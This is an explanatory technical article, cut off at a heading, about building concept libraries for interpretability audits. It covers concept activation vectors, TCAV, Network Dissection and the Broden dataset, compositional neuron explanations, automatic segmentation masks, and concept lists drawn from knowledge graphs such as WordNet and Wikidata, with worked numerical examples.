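# Building large concept libraries for automated model auditing

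## What a concept library is and how an audit uses it

A concept library is a list of ideas that people can name and recognise, each with a definition and labelled examples. An entry can be as plain as "striped" or as specialised as "orbital mechanics". Software uses the library to test what a neural network represents internally. A network's internal state consists of unlabelled numbers, and the library supplies named concepts to check them against. Much of the method comes from two 2017 papers on image classifiers, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

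A network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers computed inside the network for a given input are called its activations. A unit is one of these internal variables, such as a neuron or, in an image network, a convolutional filter, which responds to the same small pattern at every position in the picture. The activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a photograph of a zebra is one point and a photograph of a beach is another. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 axes for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and more than a million for a recent one.

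The definition of a concept is partly a matter of convention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as something that a domain expert with enough context can judge to be present or absent in a piece of text. It gives each concept a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) presents a library of more than 33,000 concepts extracted from text, where the description of "orbital mechanics" is "Motion and gravitational interactions of celestial bodies". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a set of example pictures to represent a concept, without a written definition. In both cases the computation uses only the examples, but a written definition matters because it guides whoever labels them.

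### The four stages of an audit

An automated audit goes from the list to a report on a particular model in four stages.

1. A person or a program draws up the list of concepts.
2. Each concept gets examples, some that contain it and some that do not. These labelled examples form the probe dataset.
3. The auditor runs the model on the probe dataset and records its activations. Software then fits a detector for each concept to the recorded activations. The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns "present" or "absent".
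4. The software compiles a report: which concepts it could detect, in which layers and how reliably. Some methods add which of the model's outputs depend on each concept.

The first two stages produce the library and don't require access to the model being audited, so a good library can be reused for other models. The other two stages must be repeated for each new model, and the detectors can't be reused, because the axes of one network's activation space don't correspond to those of another's.

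### The simplest detector

The simplest probe needs no training. It takes the average activation over the examples with the concept (the positives), and subtracts the average over the examples without it (the negatives):

v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space pointing from "without" to "with". To score a new input, the software multiplies each of the input's activations by the matching number in v and adds the products. The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

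Suppose a layer has only two units. The positives average (3, 1) and the negatives average (1, 1), so v = (2, 0). The halfway point, (2, 1), scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4, which becomes the threshold. A new input with activations (2.6, 0.5) scores 2 × 2.6 + 0 × 0.5 = 5.2. That is above the threshold, so the detector reports the concept as present. The second unit doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

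How well v captures the concept depends on how closely the two groups match in everything else. If the examples come in pairs that differ only in the concept, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair shares, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But if the photographs with stripes were mostly taken outdoors and the others indoors, v will point partly towards "outdoors".

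A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in activation space that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. There are several ways to compute a CAV, and they give different directions.

### Fitting the direction instead of averaging

Logistic regression finds its direction by trial and correction. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·a + b)),

where a stands for the activations, v·a for the multiply-and-add score above and b for an adjustable offset. It then adjusts v and b until p is close to 1 for the positives and close to 0 for the negatives. Averages alone no longer decide the direction. The spread of the examples matters too.

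Suppose that, within each group, the two units in the two-unit layer each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If both groups are normally distributed, the direction that separates them best is proportional to (5, −4). The second unit has a large weight even though the concept does not change its average. Take a new input with activations (2.4, 2.0). The difference of means gives 4.8, above its threshold of 4, so this method classifies the concept as present. The fitted direction gives 5 × 2.4 − 4 × 2.0 = 4, below its halfway threshold of 6, so it classifies the concept as absent. The second unit's high value suggests that the first is high for some reason unrelated to the concept, and the fitted direction corrects for this.

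That correction improves sorting, but the resulting direction can match less closely how the activations move when the concept appears. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the fitted direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. They planted artificial concepts in image datasets, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they knew the true movement. In every convolutional layer of the network they measured, the pattern was closer to that movement, while the filter separated the two groups better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction and reports that results on the Waterbirds image dataset improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

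In language models, the difference of means and logistic regression can find very different directions for the same concept. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, and tried to predict from its activations which side it would follow. At its best layer the difference of means reached an accuracy of 0.81, and logistic regression reached 0.92. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the style of the wording scored 0.80, so the difference of means barely improved on that baseline. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 across layers. Logistic regression is therefore better for reporting whether a concept is present, but the difference of means seems safer for claims about which way the activations move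 when the concept appears.

Fitting has another weakness when examples are few. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regression to 148 object concepts, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. With so many axes and so few points, it classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the classifier will work on new images, so auditors have to measure accuracy on held-out examples.

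### The original CAV method

Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2017. Their method differs from the difference of means in both the data and the fitting. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, without checking that the random ones lack stripes. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activations of one layer. The classifier's boundary is flat (a straight line in two dimensions), and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to it. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough.

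Kim and colleagues then used the CAV to test whether a concept matters to a decision. For each picture of a zebra, they calculated whether a tiny step in the "striped" direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the zebra score rises. If it rises for 80 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

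Any set of pictures yields a concept activation vector (CAV), even if the pictures have nothing in common. Meaningless CAVs were weeded out by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keeping a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

They also tested the method on a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each depended on the image. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked this dependence. Fifty people tried to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. They were right 52% of the time, when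 guessing would give 50%. The test was small and used very distinct concepts, but the concept scores did provide information that people did not get from the saliency maps.

TCAV can help an auditor look for the cause of a model's errors. One network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, and often marked mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV showed that the network's level 1 decisions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

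### Starting from a concept or from a unit

All the methods so far start from a concept and test whether the model represents it. A positive result means that the information can be read from the activations, but *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that this does not imply that the model relies on it.

An audit can also start from a unit and ask which concept on the list fits it best. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, divide the whole field along roughly this line, into explanations of single neurons and explanations of whole layers. The model for the unit-first approach is the work of Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They ran image networks on Broden, a collection they had merged from several labelled datasets, in which most concepts are outlined pixel by pixel. For each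 unit they marked the places where it was most active, using a cut-off that only 0.5% of all positions exceeded. They then compared the marked area with the outline of every concept in the collection:

score = area in both / area in either

Suppose a unit's marked area covers 1,000 pixels across the whole collection, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400 / 3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted any score above 0.04 as a match and gave the unit the label with the highest score.

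Any mixture of units is also a direction in the same space, so it was unclear whether single units deserved names. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the axes of one layer, which preserves its information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so in that network, at least, single units were much better candidates for names than arbitrary directions.

Neurons in language models have been harder to label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes single neurons that respond to diverse and seemingly unrelated inputs, so no single label fits them. Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for better units. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a much wider set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns these features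 "without a predefined property list" (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The features start out unnamed, and a unit-first audit can match them to a library just as it would match neurons.

If a concept is missing from the library, a concept-first audit doesn't test for it, and the report doesn't show the omission. With a unit-first audit, the unit that responds to the concept is still examined, but it is left unlabelled or given the label of the closest concept in the library. For one unit in a network trained on scenes, the procedure of Bau and colleagues returned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

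### Why the number of concepts matters

A detector answers one question about one model, but an auditor wants thousands of answers about each new model, without a person choosing each concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes carefully built probes for four concepts, with manual annotation for each, and lists full automation of the datasets as future work.

The choice of concepts matters because people test for what they already suspect. Kim and colleagues suspected that two widely used image classifiers were sensitive to gender and race, tested for it, and found, among other things, that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A long list drawn up in advance also covers associations that nobody suspected.

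Computing time used to be an obstacle. Fitting a thousand concepts in 30 layers, each against 30 different sets of random examples, takes 900,000 fits, or more than ten days at one second per fit. Schmalwasser and colleagues compute the direction from averages, as in the two-unit example. Their method ran 46 times faster on average than the linear classifier most often used for CAVs, which would cut the same job to under six hours. They also show that the two methods find the same direction under strict assumptions, chiefly that both groups are bell-shaped with the same spread in every direction. With detectors this quick to compute, most of the effort and risk of error lie in the library itself.

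### Four difficulties

The most obvious problem is missing concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit that matches an understandable concept scores badly if their collection doesn't include that concept. A library's coverage is how much of what an audit should find is named in the library. A coverage figure is meaningless unless it is clear what it is measured against.

Builders of a concept library must also choose its granularity, or how broad each concept should be. Madsen and colleagues count both "sports" and "dropout regularization in recurrent networks" as concepts. A detector for "animal" may work very well without showing whether the model distinguishes a Siamese cat from a tabby. But splitting every broad concept into narrow ones leaves fewer examples for each and creates more entries that overlap.

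Labelled examples also cost money. A hundred for each of a thousand concepts requires 100,000 judgements, and outlining an object pixel by pixel takes far longer than answering yes or no. Lee and colleagues single out the unit-first method's need for a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images as a strong assumption that is hard to meet.

The last difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited money, is that a library contains only concepts people can name, while a model may have learned distinctions for which nobody has a word. People can fill an ordinary gap once they think of the missing concept, but they can't add a distinction they have no name for. Feldhus and Kopf see this as the main limit of fixed lists and describe a shift towards having language models write free-form descriptions of units instead.

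## Merging image datasets that people have already labelled

The cheapest way to get labelled examples is to reuse images that other people have already labelled. By 2017, several research groups had published collections of photographs with objects, materials or textures marked by hand, each with its own purpose and list of names. Bau and colleagues drew on five of these collections to build Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Broden is old for this field, but *CE-FAM* (2025) still describes it as widely used in research on concept-based explanations.

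### How Bau and colleagues assembled Broden

Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Most of the labels are masks, which are grids the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the concept and a 0 everywhere else. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

| Type | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
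|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | Added by software | 59,250 |

The six counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because some words appear under more than one type.

The source collections often had different names for the same thing, so Bau and colleagues needed rules for merging them:

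- Labels that shared a synonym became one concept, named with an English word.
- Words for position, such as "left" and "top", were ignored, so a left leg and a right leg both count as "leg".
- The matching skipped 29 overly general synonyms. "Machine" can mean "car", for example, but using it as a link could have merged cars with unrelated equipment.
- A concept needed at least 10 example images to stay on the list.

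In Broden, one pixel can have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden lists it under "cat", "leg" and "black". The colour label came from software that gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

These rules made the list manageable but removed information. Without "left" and "right", Broden can't show that a unit responds only to the left side of something. Merging by name also assumes that a word means the same thing in every source, and labels are not always consistent across Broden's subsets. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) treats the Pascal and OpenSurfaces images as two separate test sets.

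### How many of the concepts are usable

Ten images are enough to get a concept onto the list but rarely enough to fit a reliable detector. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) required 1,000 examples per concept, which left only around 200 concepts. To fit concept activation vectors (CAVs) to whole pictures, *LG-CAV* (2024) used only images that contained a single concept, which reduced Broden to 17,746 images and 468 concepts. The usable size of a merged library therefore depends on which images the detector needs and how many.

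Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, found the same imbalance when they set out to train a network on Broden. They produced a stricter version, Broden+, with 57,095 images. To be included, an object had to appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels, and a part had to appear in at least 20 images. They also merged categories with few examples by hand, such as "concrete" into "stone", and removed objects and parts that were conceptually inconsistent. These changes reduced the number of object categories from 584 to 335, parts from 234 to 152 and materials from 32 to 26.

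Xiao and colleagues also point out that the OpenSurfaces images are only partly labelled. If a photograph shows several materials, some of them may have no label. An auditor who picks pictures without the label "wood" as negative examples may therefore pick some that contain wood.

### Scoring a unit step by step

Bau and colleagues built Broden for Network Dissection, which names a unit after the concept that best matches the image regions where the unit is most active. A convolutional unit produces a small grid of numbers for each image, so the software first turns that grid into a mask.

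1. It finds the unit's own threshold, the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole dataset. Units with generally high activations therefore get no advantage.
2. It enlarges each grid to the size of the picture's masks and fills in the values between grid points by interpolation.
3. It writes a 1 where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold and a 0 elsewhere.

The score for a unit and a concept is called the intersection over union (IoU). M(x) is the unit's mask for image x, L(x) is the concept's mask and the vertical bars count pixels:

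IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums are computed before the division and cover every image in the dataset that has at least one label of the same type as the concept. A unit's score therefore drops for every such image in which the concept appears but the unit doesn't respond. A unit that responds to stripes, for example, isn't penalized for striped shirts in street scenes where nobody labelled textures.

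Even good matches score far below 1, so the cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. In a ResNet-152 network trained to recognise places, Bau and colleagues show a unit for "dog" with an IoU of 0.216 and one for "train" with 0.293. They found that moving the cut-off changed how many units passed but not how the networks ranked. The choice of cut-off therefore matters less for comparing networks than for auditing a single network, where the number of named units is part of the result.

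The score also depends on how common a concept is. The unit's mask covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels by design. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, the IoU can't exceed about 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, even if the unit's whole mask lies inside the concept. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% can't reach 0.04. This mostly affects colours. The eleven colour names together cover every pixel, so the average colour covers about 9% of the dataset and its best possible score is about 0.055.

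Most concepts in the library have no single unit that detects them. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 774 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on places, but these covered only 84 different objects. The network may still represent many of the library's other 500 objects across several units, and a probe can find concepts represented this way.

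### How people judged the labels

A high IoU doesn't guarantee that a name makes sense to a person. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this on AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. Paid raters looked at 15 images showing the patches that had activated a unit most, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people, and the raters did not know which. The comparison covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human description.

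| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human description judged right | Network Dissection label judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (nearest the image) | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works because they leave out units that people couldn't describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of the whole layer. At conv1, the same calculation gives 22%.

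The low layers did worse mainly because Broden has too few words for what they detect. At conv1, 36 of the 57 units responded to colours and 19 to textures, but Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures. It has 584 objects, and 114 of the 194 units at conv5 responded to objects. Network Dissection called one conv1 unit "veined" where a person had written "green", and another "orange" where a person had written "color yellow". Textures are also hard for people to name. Raters accepted only 68% of the human descriptions of texture units at conv1. But they accepted 92% of the human descriptions of colour units and only 44% of the automatic ones, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the whole gap. The low ceiling on colour scores may have contributed.

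Bau and colleagues warned that Network Dissection "works only as well as the underlying data set", and they planned to add more kinds of concepts in later versions. A year later, Broden+ instead reduced the number of concepts, because a concept with few examples is of little use for training a network.

### Combining concepts into formulas

An auditor can describe more concepts with a fixed list by combining its entries. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Applied to masks, OR keeps the pixels in either one, AND keeps those in both, and NOT swaps the ones and zeros. The software then scores the combined mask with the same IoU.

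Suppose a unit fires on 200 pixels, a concept covers 400, and they overlap on 60. The IoU is 60 / (200 + 400 − 60) = 60 / 540 = 0.11. A second concept covers 100 other pixels, and the unit fires on 50 of them. Joined with OR, the two concepts cover 500 pixels and overlap with the unit on 110, so the IoU rises to 110 / (200 + 500 − 110) = 0.19.

Trying every formula would take far too long. In the setting that Mu and Andreas studied, it would require 2.8 × 10^14 operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which keeps the 10 best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the 10 best results, and repeats. This is fast, but it can miss the best formula if the first part of that formula scores badly on its own.

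Mu and Andreas tested 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on places. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and using a formula raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

Some of this improvement is automatic. Allowing longer formulas never lowers the score, because the search can always keep the short one. A long list of unrelated objects can also score well, so Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

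The formulas also exposed gaps in Broden. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures all contain vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search approximated the concept with objects that have them. It took a person to recognise what the objects had in common. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had a formula like this, with words that were not obviously related.

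The method also works on text, where some labels take almost no effort to produce. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech, and the degree of word overlap between the two sentences, all of which software can label. Several neurons followed crude rules. One pushed the network towards "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

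In the image network, units with better formulas tended to be active when the network was right (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network, the correlation was −0.60, because neurons that a few words could describe were usually shortcuts. An auditor looking for faults would want to find those neurons, so a high score is not a reliable sign of good performance.

### Making masks from a phrase

*CoSy* (2024) notes that, for images, both methods still need datasets with masks and apply mainly to convolutional units. Few such datasets exist, and an auditor whose network classifies X-rays or birds may not find one that fits.

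Open-vocabulary segmentation models remove part of this obstacle. Given a picture and a list of names, they mark which pixels belong to each name, including names that were not in their training labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such models in place of hand-made masks. The user writes a list of concepts, divided into subsets such as species, colours and body parts. For each subset, the segmentation model assigns one concept to every pixel of every picture, and the software turns the result into one mask per concept. A beam search then looks for the best formula of up to three concepts.

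Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, while La Rosa and Gilpin sort the activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and find a formula for each range.

The first test used photographs from ADE20K, which already have human masks, to compare those masks directly with a segmentation model's. It covered 512 units of a ResNet18 network trained on places. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. In the lowest, it was 0.212 and 0.219. These differences are small compared with the variation between units, so automatic masks did not noticeably lower the scores. But each score measures agreement with its own set of masks, so the IoU rises if the segmentation model and the audited network make the same mistake.

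The two kinds of mask sometimes produced different concept names even when their scores were similar. In the lowest range, 86% of the concepts were the same for both, but in the highest range only 56% were. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

The second test was closer to the intended use. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 units of a network that identifies bird species. The bird photographs had no human masks, so the older method could only run on ADE20K, where it gave some units names such as "pool table" and "car". Those units were responding to unfamiliar objects, which does little to explain how the network sorts birds. Automatic masks for a list of species, colours and body parts gave an average IoU of 0.077 in the highest range, compared with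 0.052 for the human masks from ADE20K.

A hundred people then rated the formulas from 1 to 5. For the bird network, the concepts' relevance averaged 4.30 with the new method and 1.51 with the ADE20K masks. A segmentation model with a fixed list of names scored 2.59 for relevance, but it scored higher than the new method, 3.83 to 3.32, on whether the concepts appeared in the marked areas. It often gave the label "bird", which is accurate for a photograph of a bird but useless for telling species apart.

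The user can also correct the list of concepts. One unit in the places network seemed to respond to shop windows, but the ADE20K list had no such concept, so the method had labelled the unit "trade name". La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing names and generated the masks again, and the IoU rose. A bad suggestion does little harm at this step, because the search drops any concept that doesn't improve the match. Someone still has to look at the images to notice which concepts are missing.

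Automatic masks have since been used to test other methods. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model to outline 103 concepts from Broden in photographs from COCO-Stuff, which had no labels for those concepts. They then treated the outlines as ground truth for comparing explanation methods. This saves a great deal of labour, but the comparison can't reveal the segmentation model's own errors.

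### Memory limits and incomplete lists

The segmentation model accepts any phrase, but memory limits how many it can handle at once. Before it picks a concept for a pixel, it computes a score for every concept on the list, and all these scores have to fit in memory. La Rosa and Gilpin would ideally test something like the 10,000 most common English words. At four bytes per score, the scores for a single 512 by 512 pixel image would then take about 10.5 gigabytes.

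Dividing the list into subsets reduces the memory needed, because the model processes one subset at a time. But the model must then label every pixel using only the concepts in that subset. If a subset contains only birds and the picture shows a boat, some bird's mask will include the boat. This error distorts the bird's score and can affect the formulas of other units. Adding a general entry such as "background" or "other" helps only if the segmentation model learned to use one in training.

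An incomplete list therefore does more damage here than in Broden, where a missing concept leaves some pixels without a label. A concept missing from an open-vocabulary list can spoil the masks of the concepts that are on it. Adding the missing name can also change the masks of every other concept in its subset, so the software has to generate the whole subset again. La Rosa and Gilpin saw no major changes in their formulas after doing this, but they advise users to watch for them.

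Broad and narrow names also conflict. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same subset, the model can assign only one of them to each cat, and which one it assigns depends on its training. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend putting broad and narrow names in separate subsets.

Patterns remain difficult to segment because many models were trained on fixed phrases such as "a photo of a …", which suit a tree or a chair better than a pattern of parallel lines. Newer models that take phrases, such as Meta's SAM 3, may draw better masks, but La Rosa and Gilpin expect that abstract concepts will need further training aimed at explanation. They tested only the last convolutional layer of each network, so it is unclear whether automatic masks would improve on Broden in the early layers, where colours and textures dominate.

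## Taking concepts from knowledge graphs and choosing how broad they should be

Open-vocabulary segmentation finds the pixels for any phrase, but someone still has to write the list of phrases. A knowledge graph provides a ready-made, organised list. It is a database in which each node represents a thing or idea and each labelled link represents a relation between two nodes, such as an apple being a kind of fruit or a wheel being part of a car.

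Many knowledge graphs give each meaning its own identifier. In Wikidata, the shared database behind Wikipedia and its sister projects, the fruit apple is Q89 and the company Apple is Q312. With these identifiers, a library builder doesn't have to match concepts by their English names, which is how Bau and colleagues matched them for Broden. The graphs also link each concept to broader and narrower ones, so a builder who finds "apple" too narrow can move up to "fruit" without inventing a category.

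### WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet

*Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) describes how to draw concepts from each of three free graphs that cover general knowledge.

| | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 117,000 meanings, over 82,000 of them nouns | Over 100 million items, about 23,000 of them classes | 8 million words and phrases, about 1.5 million of them English |
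| Links | Mainly "is a kind of" | Over 11,000 properties, including "subclass of" and "instance of" | 36 core relations, such as "used for" and "part of" |
| Who curates it | Linguists and lexicographers | Volunteers | Nobody centrally; it combines Wiktionary, crowd-sourced facts, word games and other graphs |
| Separate word senses | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Best use | Moving between broad and narrow concepts | Finding images and text for a chosen meaning | Finding everyday properties of a known thing |

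The WordNet counts come from *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021), and the ConceptNet counts come from *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017). Tětková and colleagues report only "over 200.000 concepts" for ConceptNet, presumably because they count differently.

A node in WordNet is a synset, a set of words that share one meaning, such as "house", "home" and "residence". ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, follows the WordNet hierarchy, so many synsets already have pictures. Wikidata is far bigger, but only a tiny share of its items are classes that could serve as concepts. Even so, Meta based the concept list of SA-Co, its dataset for SAM 3, on Wikidata. ConceptNet normally has a single node for all the meanings of a word like "lead", so a builder who starts there has to separate them afterwards.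 Tětková and colleagues also had to remove duplicates, leading articles and names of more than three words.

Tětková and colleagues combine WordNet and Wikidata. They take the hierarchy from WordNet and match each node to a Wikidata item, which links to images and articles. A person confirms each match, because matching by name alone would bring the ambiguity back. For medicine and other specialised fields, they recommend specialised graphs such as BioKG or PharmaKG. They prefer all these graphs to a list written by GPT-3, an early large language model, partly because its answers are not reproducible.

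### From the word "house" to a detector

The procedure of Tětková and colleagues starts with a word and ends with a trained detector. Their example is "house".

1. The software lists the possible meanings: a building, an American medical drama, a genre of dance music and the lower house of the United States Congress. The user picks the building, which fixes the identifier.
2. The software shows a sample of the data for that meaning, and the user checks whether it matches what they had in mind.
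3. If it doesn't, the user moves up to "building", or down to "cottage", "detached house" or "tree house", and looks at a new sample.
4. The user can add sub-concepts to make the examples more varied. The user again picks the right meaning of each one from a list.
5. The software collects images or sentences for everything the user has chosen.
6. It runs the model on these examples and fits the detectors to the activations.

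The images come from Wikimedia Commons, a free archive of over 100 million media files. The software finds every image tagged with the chosen item or one of its subclasses or instances, and draws a random sample. Images of unrelated things serve as negatives.

For text, the software splits the concept's Wikipedia article into sentences and drops those shorter than 50 or longer than 500 characters. If too few remain, it adds sentences from the articles on the concept's subclasses. The negatives are sentences from more than 25,000 randomly chosen articles.

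This produces plenty of examples for common things. Commons had 31,158 images of cats and 3,596 of sheep, while Pascal VOC, a widely used hand-labelled dataset, had 1,080 of cats and 325 of sheep. Narrow concepts had far fewer examples. "Tow truck" had 128 images and 55 sentences, and "minivan" had 156 images and 157 sentences.

The text labels are weaker than the image labels. A tag on a photograph describes what is in that photograph, but a sentence from the article on houses may be about heating or property law. A detector trained on such sentences could learn to recognise the subject of the article, even in sentences that don't mention a house.

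### How well the retrieved examples worked

For each concept, Tětková and colleagues fitted two detectors, a concept activation vector (CAV) from a linear classifier and a concept activation region, which allows a curved boundary between positive and negative examples. They usually used 200 of each and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The image models were ViT and data2vec and the text models were BERT and RoBERTa, all small by 2026 standards.

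In data2vec, detectors trained on Commons images were more accurate than those trained on Pascal VOC images for four of five object concepts. But each detector was tested on images from its own source, so the result partly reflects how easy each source is. In the later layers, the Commons detectors were 80–90% accurate on Commons images. On Pascal VOC images, they were 65–85% accurate for the original model and 73–97% accurate for a version fine-tuned to classify images. Accuracy was low and unstable with 30 or 50 positive examples, steadier above 200 and highest at 1,000.

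They also measured how much a CAV's direction depends on the data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| CAVs compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same positives, different random negatives | 0.59–0.86 |
| Same concept, images from Commons and from Pascal VOC (data2vec) | 0.15–0.35 originally, 0.2–0.5 after fine-tuning |
| Different concepts in the same family, such as apple and orange | 0.15–0.52 |
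| Unrelated concepts | 0.09–0.21 |

Changing the negatives had a moderate effect on the CAVs, but changing the source of the images had a large one. In the original data2vec, two CAVs for the same concept from different sources were less similar than CAVs for two different fruits from the same source, whose similarity averaged 0.39. The comparison is rough because the concepts weren't the same, but it suggests that a CAV's direction reflects the style of the image collection about as much as the concept. Tětková and colleagues consider their concepts robust, but the accuracy is more robust than the direction.

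In their last test, they checked whether the models group concepts as the graph does. They used three families, "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", with 23 to 47 sub-concepts each, and left out any sub-concept with fewer than 50 examples. They took three sub-concepts at a time, two from one family and one from another, and found the pair with the most similar CAVs. Pairs of fruits or vehicles were the closest about 90% of the time and pairs of sports about 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Unrelated pairs were the closest only about 10% of the time.

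"Sport" did worse, probably because it is so broad. Half of its direct sub-concepts divide into several more, while only two or three of the sub-concepts of "fruit" and "motor vehicle" do.

### Too broad or too narrow

A broad concept mixes examples that have little in common, and the most common kind can dominate. Tětková and colleagues found 1,818 images for "fruit" and 1,431 for "apple". Their counts don't show how far the two sets overlap, but if the fruit set included every apple picture, 79% of it would be apples. A detector that recognised only apples would find 79% of the fruit in a test set from the same source. If that test set had equal numbers of fruit and non-fruit images and the detector raised no false alarms, its accuracy would be 89%, and it would look like a good fruit detector. To prevent this, a builder can take the same number of examples from each sub-type, and an auditor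 can measure separately how many bananas, berries and apples the detector finds.

Narrow concepts cause different problems. They have few examples, as in the tow truck case. They also overlap with their neighbours, so a detector for one kind of fruit is likely to respond to others. The list of concepts also becomes very long. WordNet has 82,000 noun synsets, so collecting 200 positive examples for each would require 16.4 million examples.

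Models may also represent narrow concepts less clearly than broad ones. Aspillaga and colleagues trained probes on nine language models and sets of word vectors, from word2vec to BERT and T5, to judge whether one WordNet concept was a kind of another. Overall F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections, were between 0.77 and 0.84, but for most models the score fell as concepts became more specific. They attribute this to broad concepts like "animal" occurring more often and in more varied contexts. The result is consistent with *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which reports that language models learn broad categories faster than narrow ones.

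The number of steps from the top of a graph is a poor guide to a concept's breadth. Between "animal" and "fish", for example, WordNet has technical categories such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". A builder who takes every node at the third level will get a mixture of everyday words and specialist terms.

### How language models arrange broad and narrow concepts

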